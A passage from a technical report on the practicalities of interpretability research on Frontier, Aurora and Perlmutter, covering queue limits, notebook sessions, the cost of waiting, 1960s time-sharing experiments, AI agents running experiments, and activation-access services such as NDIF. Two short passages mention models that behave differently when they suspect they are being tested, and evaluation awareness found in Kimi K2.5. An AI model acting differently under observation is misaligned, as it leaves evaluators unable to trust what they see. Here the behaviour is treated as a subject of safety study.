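The notebook service is more restricted. In April 2026, OLCF's *Jupyter on Frontier* described it as experimental and reachable only from the network of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). Connections from elsewhere time out. Anyone with a standard OLCF account may use the service, but a researcher at a university or company would have to visit the laboratory or get onto its network some other way. No title in OLCF's software news up to 1 July 2026 mentions a change to Jupyter, so the restriction probably still applies.

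Users who can reach the service normally get one node for one hour, and JupyterHub ignores any other node count or duration they enter. These sessions run in a separate "service" partition, which OLCF describes as readily available. It has 64 nodes, less than 1 per cent of the machine. At one node each, at most 64 people can have a notebook there at once, and they share the partition with small debugging jobs and other on-demand services.

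Closing the browser tab does not release the node, so a notebook can occupy one of the 64 nodes for the rest of its hour unless the user stops the server by hand. Anyone who needs more than one node or one hour can start a notebook in the debug class or the ordinary queue, but the five-minute cutoff applies there too, and those nodes are in much greater demand.

OLCF explains how researchers who prefer an editor on their own computer can connect VS Code to a Frontier notebook server with an access token. They still have to start the server through the website first, so using VS Code does not avoid the network restriction or make the session longer.

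OLCF also runs an older notebook service that does not use Frontier's nodes. Its standard version offers 32 processors and 32 GB of memory, and its GPU version has one Nvidia V100. OLCF warns that the GPUs are limited and may all be in use. Sessions end after an hour without activity, but OLCF gives no maximum length for an active session.

A V100 has enough memory for a 2-billion-parameter model, so this service could be useful for testing code. However, it offers only old versions of Nvidia's software, and users have to reinstall their Python packages for Frontier, whose GPUs come from AMD. The version without a GPU may be more useful. It can read the same files as Frontier, so a researcher could save activations during a short Frontier session and study them for hours without holding a Frontier node.

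### Aurora

Aurora has two debugging queues, both with a one-hour limit. The "debug" queue accepts jobs of one or two nodes and can use up to 64 nodes in total, which it shares with other queues. The "debug-scaling" queue accepts jobs of 2 to 256 nodes. ALCF allows each user one job, running or waiting, in each queue. Someone who needs two nodes could presumably alternate between the queues, starting to load the model in one session before the other ends.

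ALCF's JupyterHub covers Polaris and Sophia, a smaller Argonne machine, but is "not yet available on Aurora", according to ALCF's *Running JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebook on Aurora*. Users can run a notebook on Aurora without it, after installing Jupyter and setting up login keys once. For each session they then have to:

1. log in, request a node with `qsub -I` and wait for the prompt;
2. note the node's name and start Jupyter on it;
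3. open an encrypted connection from their own computer through a login node to that node;
4. paste the address that Jupyter prints into a browser.

This takes perhaps two or three minutes for someone who has done it before, and they have to repeat it every session because the node's name changes. Two-factor login may add a few seconds to each new connection. The delay is noticeable in a one-hour session but not a serious obstacle. The method needs only a terminal and a browser, so it should work from a university office, unlike Frontier's notebook service.

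ALCF says users can connect to a node in any of their running jobs, including batch jobs, so a researcher doesn't have to be present when the job starts. They could submit a batch job to the capacity queue that loads the model and starts Jupyter, then connect when they get to work. The queue allows jobs of up to seven days. If a seven-day job started at 3 a.m. and the researcher connected at 9 a.m., it would sit idle for only about six of its 168 hours.

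Polaris is easier to use for small models. Each node has four Nvidia A100s with about 160 GB of memory in total, and JupyterHub requests the node and connects the browser to it. Foreman (2025), in *Jupyter Notebooks on Supercomputers*, gives a range of 5 to 60 minutes for sessions through Argonne's service and warns that closing the browser leaves the node occupied, as on Frontier. Code that works on Polaris may need changes for Aurora's Intel GPUs.

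### How Perlmutter delivers nodes within minutes

Perlmutter's interactive class allows up to four nodes for four hours, and each user can have two sessions at once. According to *Interactive Jobs*, NERSC aims to provide the nodes within six minutes of a request. Slurm cancels requests that take longer, unless the user has chosen a longer wait. A related class offers one or two GPUs on a shared node, also for four hours. NERSC asks people with many short runs to keep one session open and run everything in it, which would also suit an interpretability researcher.

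The "jupyter" class allows notebooks on up to four nodes for six hours, with one session per user. NERSC lets users choose a single GPU or a whole node, or make a larger request through a menu. It also offers free notebooks on login nodes, and these can stay open for much longer. As on Frontier, a researcher could use one to study saved activations without holding a GPU node.

Several rules help NERSC to start these sessions quickly:

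- **High priority:** Interactive and notebook jobs enter the queue above ordinary ones, so they are first in line for any node that comes free.
- **Preemption:** If no node is free, NERSC can stop interruptible jobs, such as those in the "preempt" class from section 5, and give their nodes to a notebook.
- **Discounts:** The low rates for such jobs encourage people to submit them.
- **Small sessions:** The limits on nodes, hours and sessions per user keep a few people from taking all the available capacity.
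- **Adjustment:** NERSC tracks how often notebook requests fail, and changes its queue rules or discounts when too many do.

The interactive class also rejects batch scripts. Users have to request its nodes from a terminal, which makes this fast route harder to use for a large unattended sweep.

NERSC does not guarantee any of this. It says notebooks become harder to start when the machine is busy or few interruptible jobs are running. There seems to be no published record of how often it meets the six-minute aim or how many notebook requests fail. The share of requests that Slurm cancelled, broken down by time of day and number of nodes, would be more useful than an average wait. Slurm normally cancels interactive requests after six minutes, so nearly every session that starts will have started within that time, however many others failed.

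### What each session can hold

The table uses the memory estimates from section 2, with weights at 16 bits and a tenth of the memory left free.

| Session | Nodes | Longest session | Sessions per user | Cancelled if not started within | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Jupyter | 1 | 1 hour | Not stated | 5 minutes | No | No |
| Frontier, debug | No stated limit | 2 hours | 1 | No stated limit | Yes, 2 nodes | Yes, 5 nodes |
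| Aurora, debug | 1–2 | 1 hour | 1 | No stated limit | Yes, 2 nodes | No |
| Aurora, debug-scaling | 2–256 | 1 hour | 1 | No stated limit | Yes, 2 nodes | Yes, 3 nodes |
| Perlmutter, shared interactive | 1–2 GPUs | 4 hours | 2 | 6 minutes | No | No |
| Perlmutter, interactive | 1–4 | 4 hours | 2 | 6 minutes, or longer if requested | Yes, 3 nodes | No |
| Perlmutter, Jupyter | 1–4 | 6 hours | 1 | 10 minutes | Yes, 3 nodes | No |
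| Perlmutter, debug | 1–8 | 30 minutes | 2 running | No stated limit | Yes, 3 nodes | Yes, 7 nodes |

Every "yes" for Perlmutter depends on getting nodes with 80 GB GPUs. Four standard nodes have only 640 GB of GPU memory in total, too little for the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. The larger-memory nodes are a small part of the machine, and NERSC gives no separate target for how quickly it can provide them. Getting three of them within six minutes is probably much harder than getting one standard node.

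### Debugging a hook on a small model

A hook is code that a researcher attaches to a layer to save or replace its activations. Common mistakes include changing the wrong token position and assuming the wrong shape for the data. To find such a mistake, the researcher runs one prompt, inspects the numbers, edits a line and tries again.

Suppose the model takes two minutes to start and each attempt takes three minutes, mostly spent reading and typing. A one-hour session allows 19 attempts, a two-hour session 39 and a four-hour session 79. An hour should be enough for most bugs of this kind, so all three machines can handle the task once a session starts.

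Perlmutter is the most convenient, because a notebook with one GPU is enough and the researcher can request it from anywhere. Frontier's notebook service is about as convenient for people on the ORNL network, and others can use a shell prompt in the debug class. On Aurora, a shell prompt may also be quicker than setting up a notebook for a single bug.

For someone working at a prompt, keeping Python open is better than running a script from the beginning each time, because the model usually stays loaded after a command fails. Rerunning a failed script means loading the model again, which takes little time for a small model but could take several minutes for Llama 3.1 405B.

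A researcher can find many hook bugs on a laptop with a very small model, and use the session on Frontier or Aurora only to catch problems specific to AMD or Intel GPUs.

### Exploring a very large model

A large model also complicates the notebook itself. The notebook's Python program runs on a single node, while the model's weights are spread over several, so the researcher needs software that starts a process on every node, sends each command to all of them and collects the activations. Hooks may have to work differently too, because each GPU may hold only part of a layer. A hook that worked on Gemma-2-2B could therefore fail on Llama 3.1 405B, and the researcher would have to find the mistake while holding several nodes.

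The number of experiments in a session varies widely. The table below assumes 10 minutes to start the software and load the weights and 15 minutes per experiment.

| Model | Frontier, debug or ordinary queue | Aurora, debug queues | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 3 | 15 in an interactive session, 23 in a notebook |
| Mistral Large 4 | 7 | 3 | 1, in the debug class |

For the 405-billion-parameter model, Perlmutter has a clear advantage if the larger-memory nodes are available, because one notebook session covers most of a working day. On Frontier, a researcher would need three or four sessions instead, with a wait of unknown length before each. On Aurora, a session allows only three experiments, which is too few for much exploration, so the capacity queue is a better choice despite the risk of a longer wait.

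The ranking of the machines changes for Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. The model needs seven nodes on Perlmutter, where interactive and notebook sessions are limited to four. The debug class allows eight nodes, but only for 30 minutes, which is enough to load the model and run one experiment. Longer jobs have to use the regular class, where they don't start as quickly. Frontier and Aurora have fewer conveniences, but the model needs only five nodes on Frontier and three on Aurora, and the ordinary options for small jobs on both machines allow that.

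The difference is even larger for Kimi K3. It needs 13 nodes on Frontier and fewer on Aurora, which Frontier's debug class and Aurora's debug-scaling queue allow. On Perlmutter it needs 20 nodes, far more than any of that machine's sessions in the table provides.

Compressing the weights to 8-bit integers would halve these memory needs and bring some models within reach of the easier sessions:

- Llama 3.1 405B would take up 405 GB and fit on the single Frontier node that the notebook service provides, with about 107 GB left over.
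- Mistral Large 4 would take up 1 TB and fit on two Aurora nodes in the debug queue, or on four of Perlmutter's larger-memory nodes in a six-hour notebook.

Compression software may not work equally well on all three kinds of GPU. Compression also makes the activations slightly inaccurate, so a researcher who explores this way should check the most important results at 16 bits in a batch job. That check is planned in advance, so it can start at any hour.

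## What waiting costs research that proceeds by trial and error

A researcher with a model already loaded can run about 30 short experiments in a working day, but only two if each has to wait four hours in a queue. Submitting several experiments together recovers much of this loss, but only when the researcher knows in advance what to run.

### How many experiments fit into a day

Each experiment in exploratory work is a cycle of thinking, waiting in the queue and running. The number of these cycles in a day is

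cycles = H ÷ (t + q + r)

where H is the length of the working day, t the thinking time, q the queue wait and r the run time. Suppose thinking takes 10 minutes and the run takes five, which add up to the 15 minutes per experiment used in section 5. An eight-hour day then holds 32 cycles if there is no wait. A six-minute wait, the longest NERSC aims for in its interactive class, reduces this to about 23, and a four-hour wait to fewer than two. Someone who submits a job at 9 a.m. gets the result just after 1 p.m., submits another, and reads that one the next morning.

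The same wait does much less harm when runs are long. If each run took two hours instead of five minutes, a six-minute wait would reduce the number of cycles by about 4 per cent rather than 29 per cent.

Over many days, the number of cycles a researcher can complete depends more on the average wait than on the median. At the French physics centre in section 4, half of the jobs waited less than 17 seconds, which would allow 31 cycles a day, but the average wait of 44 minutes allows only eight. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because part of the longest waits falls at night, when the researcher isn't working.

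### Waiting once per session

In an interactive session, the researcher waits once for a whole series of experiments. The table gives the average number of experiments in an eight-hour day, ignoring the time it takes to load the model.

| Queue wait | Separate job for each experiment | Two-hour sessions | One session for the rest of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 minutes | 23 | 30 | 32 |
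| 30 minutes | 11 | 26 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 21 | 28 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 11 | 16 |

Eight experiments fit into a two-hour session, so a 30-minute wait for the session adds less than four minutes per experiment on average. Even after a four-hour wait, a researcher can run 16 experiments if the session lasts for the rest of the day.

If the model takes 10 minutes to load, separate jobs allow only 19 experiments a day even with no queue.

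### Submitting experiments together

A researcher can also submit k experiments at once. If they start together and run side by side, the researcher can run k times as many experiments a day as the formula gives. With a four-hour wait, submitting eight at a time gives 15 a day, and matching a day without waits takes 17 at a time. Eight single-GPU experiments fit on one Frontier node, so running them together uses no more node-hours than running one. More results take longer to read, however. If each extra result takes two minutes, submitting 17 at a time gives about 28 experiments a day rather than 32.

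Putting many experiments into one job works well when the researcher can list the variants beforehand. Suppose someone wants to know where Gemma-2-2B represents the fact that Dallas is in Texas. They can patch the activations at each of the model's 26 layers. They will want the result for layer 6 whatever happens at layer 5, so all 26 experiments can go into one job.

But suppose the results show a strong effect at layer 12, at the last word of the prompt instead of at "Dallas". The obvious next experiment is to find out which neurons matter at that layer and position. The researcher could not have submitted it with the first 26, because they didn't yet know which layer or position to examine.

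They could try to cover the possibilities in advance. If each experiment has b plausible outcomes and each outcome suggests a different follow-up, planning m steps ahead takes

runs = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(m−1)

With three outcomes and three steps, that is 13 runs, and the researcher ends up using only three of them.

Planning several steps at a time can still save a lot of time. An investigation with 20 steps, each dependent on the one before, takes five hours without waits. With a four-hour wait before each step, it takes 85 working hours, or more than ten days. Planning three steps at a time reduces this to seven rounds and about 30 hours, but uses more than four times as much computing. Planning five steps at a time would take 121 runs per round. Outcomes further ahead are also harder to guess, and the plan fails as soon as a run produces a result the researcher did not list, though finding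 such results is much of the point of exploring.

A bug in shared code can also ruin a whole group of experiments. If a hook changes the wrong token position, all 26 results are useless, and the researcher finds this out four hours later. Testing one variant in a debug session first would usually catch the mistake.

### Experiments with time-sharing and batch processing

The model counts experiments, but the number a researcher runs may not be proportional to how much they learn. The closest experimental evidence comes from the 1960s, when computing centres were choosing between batch processing and time-sharing. Under batch processing, programmers handed in a job and collected the output, often several hours later. Time-sharing let many people use one computer from their own terminals. The computer ran each program for a fraction of a second in turn, so short runs finished almost at once.

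*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) describes two experiments at the System Development Corporation in California. In the first, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each debugged two programs, one that solved equations and one that found the path through a maze. They debugged one at a terminal and the other under simulated batch processing, in which they gave written instructions to a member of staff and got the output two hours later.

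In the second experiment, nine trainees wrote a sorting program and solved a puzzle with cubes. In the batch-like condition, they had to quit the system after every run and sometimes queue for a terminal, usually for minutes rather than hours.

*Time-sharing and batch-processing* (Gold, 1969) studied people who used a computer to solve a problem rather than to write a program. At MIT, 60 students ran a small building firm in a simulated construction industry and tried to find the most profitable decision rules. The batch group waited about six hours for results during the day and ten overnight, according to Harold Sackman's review in a 1968 conference volume from AFIPS, a federation of computing societies.

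| Task | People | Delay under batch | Average hours, time-sharing | Average hours, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging the equation program | 12 | 2 hours | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Debugging the maze program | 12 | 2 hours | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Sorting program (trainees) | 9 | Usually minutes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9 | Usually minutes | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| Simulated building firm | 60 | 6 to 10 hours | 15.5 | 19.3 |

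Time-sharing users needed fewer hours on every task, but the results for the 12 experienced programmers are weak. Their hours include time spent waiting for output, so part of the difference is the delay that the experimenters imposed. The gap of 15.7 hours on the equation program equals about eight two-hour waits. The programmers also differed in speed, taking from six to 170 hours on that program. The overall difference between the two conditions became statistically significant only after Sackman and his colleagues transformed the data and adjusted for coding skill.

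Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the time-sharing system was also a poor example of its kind. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, he points out that any change to the source code meant recompiling the whole program, which took 10 to 15 minutes at the terminal for the equation solver. On a better system, changing a line took about 10 seconds. The experiment may therefore have understated the benefit of quick results.

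The trainees' advantage from time-sharing was considerably larger than the time they spent waiting for terminals. Sackman and colleagues suggest that people with constant access don't have to "warm up" and remember their problem again before each run. Having to quit after every run may also have slowed the trainees, much as reloading a model slows someone who submits separate jobs. But the difference in hours was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and both groups used a programming language designed for interactive work.

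Gold's experiment is probably the most relevant to interpretability, because the students were exploring a simulated system by trial and error and the delays lasted hours. The time-sharing group made an average profit of $1,404, compared with $1,215 for the batch group, and independent raters judged that its members understood the problem better. The total cost was about the same, because the time-sharing students used the computer more but spent less of their own time. Gold adds that time-sharing could have been significantly cheaper if its users had stopped once they matched the batch group's performance.

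The loss from waiting was smaller than one might expect from the cycle model. With waits of six hours or more, the batch group could complete very few cycles a day, yet its profit was only 13 per cent lower. People may learn the most from their first few experiments, or the students may have used each run better when they had fewer. Their task was also easier to plan than most exploratory research, because they had a stated goal and a score.

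Another study in Sackman's review suggests that people do not always use the speed available to them. Lyle Smith compared ordinary batch processing with "instant" batch, which returned results within minutes, in a programming class of 127 students at Stanford. Even with instant batch, the median time between a student's runs was 205 minutes, and it was an estimated 450 with ordinary batch. These intervals presumably included classes, meals and sleep. If the gap between a researcher's experiments is also closer to three hours than to 15 minutes, a six-minute wait hardly matters.

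Sackman reviewed five experiments and put the median saving from time-sharing at roughly 25 per cent of people's working time. He also faulted all five for not making clear whether people kept working on the problem while they waited for results, which makes it hard to tell how much of the waiting time was lost.

### Half-second delays

Modern experiments measure people's behavior more closely, but with much shorter delays. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer (2014) asked 16 people experienced in data analysis to explore two large datasets, one of airline flights and one of location check-ins made on phones. For one dataset, the software added half a second to operations such as selecting or zooming. Participants had up to 30 minutes with each dataset and said aloud what they noticed.

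With the delay, participants made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute, although they did not spend less time on the task. They also made more use of a colour control that the delay did not affect. Participants who had the delay in their first session also made observations at a lower rate in their second session, which had no delay.

The study was small, and one of the two researchers classified most of the comments. The researchers counted ideas without rating their quality, so the participants may have lost mainly trivial observations.

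Battle (2017) also found that delays in visualisation software changed how people analysed data, and that the effect grew with the delay. People who already knew the subject were more susceptible, so expert researchers may be especially affected if the same holds for longer waits.

Liu and Heer's result for a half-second delay should not be extrapolated to a four-hour wait, however, because some of the effect probably comes from perception. When a chart responds within about a tenth of a second, people see continuous movement, and a half-second delay breaks it up. No one perceives a series of interpretability experiments as continuous movement, even without a queue.

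The change in strategy seems more likely to carry over to interpretability research. If every new run means a long wait, researchers may prefer questions they can answer from saved activations, even when an intervention would tell them more. This loss would not show up in a count of completed experiments.

### Whether waiting makes people plan better

Critics of time-sharing argued that it made programmers lazy. If a run takes only a few seconds, people may try things at random when they could have found the answer by thinking. Batch processing gave them a reason to check their work at a desk first.

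There is some evidence for this. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne in which people solving a sliding-tile puzzle planned more and made fewer moves when each move required typing a command instead of pressing a key. The 12 experienced programmers also used less computer time under batch, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The one study in Sackman's review that favoured batch processing involved four students. Under batch, they spent about 46 hours of their own time on the tasks, compared with 95 under time-sharing, and compiled their programs less than half as often. But they had learned to program on batch systems and kept their batch habits at the terminal. They also took longer to finish under batch, 46 days compared with 29.5 under time-sharing.

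Planning helps most when people can work out the result of a move without making it, as they can with a sliding-tile puzzle. No one can predict what Llama 3.1 405B will do after a change to 13 of its neurons. Researchers should still write down what they expect before an important experiment, since this makes it harder to explain away a surprise, but they don't need a four-hour queue to do it.

The argument about wasted computing is also weaker for this kind of research. Lampson calculated that the programmers' time in the 1966 experiment cost more than twice as much as the computer time. Similarly, most interpretability projects are much more likely to run short of researchers' time than of node-hours.

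### Doing something else during the wait

Researchers can spend a queue wait reading papers, writing up results or working on other projects. When they return to the experiment, they lose some time remembering where they were.

Suppose recalling the details takes 10 minutes, so each experiment needs 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. With a 30-minute wait, three projects in rotation would fill the day and allow 24 experiments, compared with 11 for a single project with no switching. But each project would advance only eight steps, a quarter as many as it could without waits. With a four-hour wait, the researcher would need 14 projects to stay fully occupied, more than anyone could keep track of.

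When waits last several hours, it makes more sense to run one or two experiments a day and spend the rest of the time reading and writing. This suits a project near its end, when most of the remaining work is writing and a few planned checks, but early on there may be little to write about until more results arrive. Unpredictable waits also make it harder to switch between tasks, because a job expected to wait all afternoon may start after five minutes, just as the researcher has turned to something else.

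### Using small models on local GPUs

Many researchers can avoid the queue. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold Gemma-2-9B, and most of the projects in section 2 used models of that size or smaller. Someone with such a card can write and debug code on a small model and use a supercomputer only for experiments that need a large model.

If a share p of the experiments runs locally without a wait, the average cycle takes

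t + r + (1 − p) × q

If the wait for the supercomputer is four hours, a researcher who runs three quarters of the experiments locally averages 6.4 experiments a day, compared with 1.9 when none are local. If nine tenths are local, the average is about 12. Waiting for the remaining tenth would still take more than 60 per cent of the day, unless the researcher did other work in the meantime.

The value of p depends on the question, and for a bug in a hook it is close to 1. But suppose Llama 3.1 405B sometimes acts differently when a prompt hints that someone is testing it, while the version with 8 billion parameters never does. The researcher can check the code on the small model but can't study the cause there, because the small model doesn't have the behaviour. Nearly every exploratory experiment needs the large model, so p is close to 0 for the part of the project that matters most.

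Cases like this could matter for safety, since a model needs a certain amount of ability before it can behave well under observation while pursuing other aims. Even if both models show a behaviour, they may produce it in different ways. It is often reasonable to explore on the small model and confirm the main results on the large one, and a batch queue is fine for the confirmation. If the confirmation fails, though, the researcher has to start exploring again on the large model.

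### When AI agents run the experiments

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, then uses the result to choose the next one. Agents can take over some of the cycle because they can write and run code. Suppose an agent needs one minute to read a result and prepare the next experiment, and each run still takes five minutes.

| Queue wait before each experiment | Person, 8-hour day | Agent, 24-hour day |
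|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 240 |
| 6 minutes | 23 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 11 | 40 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 6 |

A six-minute wait halves the number of experiments the agent can run and reduces the person's by less than a third. With a four-hour wait, waiting takes up 98 per cent of the agent's cycle, so the cycle is only about 4 per cent shorter than the person's even though the agent thinks ten times faster. Almost all of the agent's advantage then comes from working through the night.

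Agents can also follow many lines of investigation at once without the 10 minutes that a person might need to recall each one. With a four-hour wait, 41 parallel branches would give as many experiments a day as one branch without waits. But the waits still slow down each branch, so the 20-step investigation from earlier would take the agent more than three days instead of two hours.

The job limits described in section 5 would make it hard to run 41 branches as separate jobs. Putting eight single-GPU branches into each Frontier job would cut the number of jobs to six, but the branches in each job would have to start together. A branch that finished early would have to wait for the next job unless the agent continued it within the same session.

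Sessions suit agents much better than separate jobs do. An agent with these timings could run 20 experiments in two hours, compared with a person's eight, and would keep its GPU busy for five minutes out of every six. It could also use a session that starts at 3 a.m., which would remove one of the main drawbacks of long or unpredictable waits and would make slower queues, such as Frontier's extended partition, more useful for exploration.

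People would still have to decide which results to believe. Reading 240 experiments at two minutes each would take a researcher an eight-hour day. The researcher could ask the agent to select the important ones, but a mistake early in a branch might go unnoticed while the agent built another hundred experiments on it. Checking the agent's direction every few hours would limit the damage, and the project would not have to queue again after each check as long as the agent kept its session.

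## Keeping a model loaded between experiments

Researchers can avoid most queue waits and loading times by keeping one copy of a model on the GPUs and sending it one experiment after another. A single user can do this inside a long batch job. Argonne and Oak Ridge also run services that keep models loaded, but these return text rather than activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, gives researchers access to the activations of shared models.

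### A server inside a batch job

A pilot job is one long batch job inside which many small tasks run without queueing again. For interpretability, its main program would be a server that holds the model in GPU memory and accepts requests:

1. The researcher submits a batch script that starts the server instead of an experiment.
2. Once the job has its nodes, the server loads the model and writes its node's name and a secret key to a file that only the researcher can read.
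3. A notebook on a login node, or on the researcher's own computer, uses that file to connect.
4. Each notebook cell sends a prompt and a description of what to read or change. The server runs the model and returns the result.
5. The researcher cancels the job when the work is done.

If the model runs in a separate server program, restarting the notebook doesn't unload it. For one person using a model that fits on one node, starting Jupyter inside the batch job is simpler, as suggested for Aurora in section 6. A server is worth the extra work when the model needs several nodes, or when colleagues or an AI agent will also use it.

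Anthropic has a similar private system called Garçon. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* that each user needs a separate copy of the model because Garçon lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. A pilot job also needs a separate copy for each user. The table gives the charge for the longest small job on each leadership machine, using the node counts from section 2 with a tenth of the memory left free.

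| Model | Frontier, "extended", 24 hours | Aurora, "capacity", 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 nodes, 48 node-hours | 2 nodes, 336 node-hours |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5 nodes, 120 node-hours | 3 nodes, 504 node-hours |
| Kimi K3 | 13 nodes, 312 node-hours | 8 nodes, 1,344 node-hours |

At 15 minutes per experiment, the Frontier job covers one working day and up to 32 experiments, and the Aurora job covers five working days and up to 160. With Llama 3.1 405B, each experiment uses 1.5 node-hours on Frontier and 2.1 on Aurora, compared with about 0.6 in a two-hour Frontier session with seven experiments. The longer jobs use more because they hold their nodes through nights and weekends, when the researcher isn't working. The researcher can use some of that idle time by leaving a planned sweep for the server to run overnight.

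The server stops when its job reaches the time limit. Aurora's capacity queue allows each user two running jobs, so a second server can load the model before the first one ends. Frontier's extended partition allows only one, so the model is unavailable until the next job starts and loads it. The overlapping two-hour jobs from section 5 are an alternative, but five of them would have to start on time to cover a working day.

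A node failure would also stop the server. If each node had a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any day (an invented figure), a two-node server running for a week would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of losing a node, and a 14-node server about 9 per cent. A script can restart a crashed server, but it can't replace a lost node.

Reaching the server from outside may also take some work. On Aurora, the researcher can open an encrypted connection through a login node, as for a notebook. Exchanging files should work on any of the machines. The notebook writes each request to the shared file system, and the server checks for new requests every second or so. If the server accepts network connections, it needs the secret key, because without it another user of the machine who found the right address might be able to run code under the researcher's account.

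### How Argonne's service works

Argonne has automated much of this for people who only want a model's replies. Its inference endpoints are web addresses where a program can send a prompt and get a reply. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind them, the Federated Inference Resource Scheduling Toolkit.

A request first goes to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that checks the user's identity and logs the request. The gateway passes it to Globus Compute, a cloud service for running functions on remote computers, and Globus Compute forwards it to software on an Argonne cluster. If the model is already loaded ("hot"), it starts processing the request with little delay. If the model isn't loaded ("cold"), the software submits a job to the scheduler, waits for nodes and loads the weights. The reply returns by the same route. Users never write a batch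 script, and they can check whether a model is running, starting or queued.

The main cluster is Sophia, which has 24 nodes with eight A100s each. ALCF reserves ten of these nodes for the service. Five keep popular models loaded, and the other five load less popular ones on request. One of these may take 10 to 15 minutes to load, somewhat longer than the 10 minutes assumed in section 6. ALCF unloads it after two hours without use, or after 24 hours regardless of use.

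Tanikanti and colleagues compared requests sent through FIRST with requests sent directly to the program running the model, Llama 3.3 70B, on one Sophia node:

| Measurement | Through FIRST | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to a full reply, at one request per second | 9.2 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Median time to a full reply, with 1,000 requests sent at once | 46.9 seconds | 80.2 seconds |
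| Replies per second under heavy load | 9.2 | 5.8 |

FIRST adds about six seconds per reply when traffic is light but handles heavy traffic better. The researchers attribute its advantage in heavy traffic to the gateway, which holds back requests that would otherwise overwhelm the model's server. In another test, spreading the load over four copies of the model raised the rate from 8.3 to 23.9 replies per second and cut the median response time from 54.5 to 16.0 seconds.

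Six seconds hardly matters to someone who spends ten minutes thinking between experiments. But a sweep of the 459,000 neurons from section 2 would add about 33 days of overhead if it sent each forward pass separately, so a service for interpretability has to accept a whole sweep as one request.

FIRST has a batch mode that loads the model in a dedicated job and processes a large set of prompts from a file. It took 409 seconds to answer 1,000 prompts with the same 70-billion-parameter model. In the service's first ten months, 49 batches contained more than half of its 8.7 million requests.

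### Oak Ridge's service

As of June 2026, OLCF offers a similar service with fewer models. Its documentation lists:

- gpt-oss-120b, a text model from OpenAI;
- nemotron-nano-fp8, a smaller text model from Nvidia;
- apriel-1.6-15b-thinker, which also accepts images;
- nomic-embed-text-v2-moe, which produces embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

OLCF notes that this list is incomplete and that users can request the full list from the service. To get access, a researcher must have an OLCF project and email the support team to explain how the project will use the service. After that, requests require an access token but no batch job. OLCF does not state in the documentation which hardware the models run on or how long replies take.

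Argonne's list is longer and includes models of more interest to interpretability researchers, such as Llama 3.1 405B and several of Google's Gemma models. Argonne does not keep the 405B model always loaded, so the first person to use it on a given day may have to wait for it to load.

### Why replies are not enough

Neither laboratory documents a way to read or change activations. Both services use OpenAI's request format, in which a program sends text, and in some cases images, and receives text. For most of the experiments in section 2, an open-weight model behind such an interface is no more useful than a commercial one.

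Both services offer embeddings, but these are no substitute. An embedding is normally a single list of numbers for a whole text, and it comes from a model trained to produce embeddings. The researcher cannot choose the layer or token position, or put a changed value back into the model.

The services could still help with other parts of a project. In *ADAG*, for example, one language model wrote labels for groups of neurons and another judged 2,000 steered replies. Argonne's batch mode accepts up to 150,000 requests per file, so it could handle judging on that scale, and the researcher's own nodes would only have to hold the model under study.

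What is still missing is mostly software. Both laboratories run their models with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models quickly. *vLLM-Lens* describes a plugin that adds access to activations. With each request, a user can ask for the activations at a chosen layer or add a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's behaviour. vLLM processes many people's prompts together, so the plugin tracks which part of the computation belongs to which request and changes only that part.

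In a test that saved activations from one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model, the plugin was about 20 per cent slower than plain vLLM but eight times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library. Its developers tuned it on the cluster they used for the comparison, which may have favoured it. Running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a one-trillion-parameter model, took them under four and a half minutes on 16 H100s.

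Read and colleagues (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising when someone is testing it) in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. This is a real example of the problem with small models described in section 7.

The plugin works only with the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. That is enough for many probing and steering experiments, but not for finding individual neurons or computing the gradients for an attribution graph.

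Size limits could also restrict experiments. ALCF caps each request at 10 MB. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 405B fits easily, at 33 KB, but if the same cap applied to replies, one reply could hold activations from a single layer for about 300 tokens, or from every layer for only two tokens. Researchers would then need to do some of the analysis on the server and return only the result.

### How an experiment runs on NDIF

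NDIF does this. Researchers describe an experiment in NNsight, the library mentioned in section 2, and NDIF runs it on a shared copy of the model. With a recent version of the library, an experiment can be as short as this:

```
from nnsight import TransformersModel

llama = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B")
with llama.trace("Dallas is a city in", remote=True):
    llama.model.layers[5].output[:] = 0
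    later = llama.model.layers[20].output.save()
```

The two indented lines set the output of one layer to zero and save the output of a later one. They run remotely, so the researcher's computer never needs the weights. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the same code runs locally without `remote=True`, so a researcher can develop an experiment on a small model and then switch to a large one on NDIF by changing the model name.

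In the version Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, the library turned the indented lines into an "intervention graph", a record of each operation and the values it needs. Some connections in the graph take a value out of the model's computation, and others put one back. The graph cannot contain loops, so using an activation from layer 20 to change layer 5, which runs earlier, requires a second forward pass.

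The library sends this graph to NDIF, where it joins a queue for the requested model. When its turn comes, the server begins a forward pass, pauses at each layer listed in the graph, carries out the researcher's operations and continues with the changed values. If the model is split across many GPUs, the server gathers the pieces of an activation so that the researcher's code can work on the whole of it, then divides it up again. The server sends only the values marked with `save` back over the internet.

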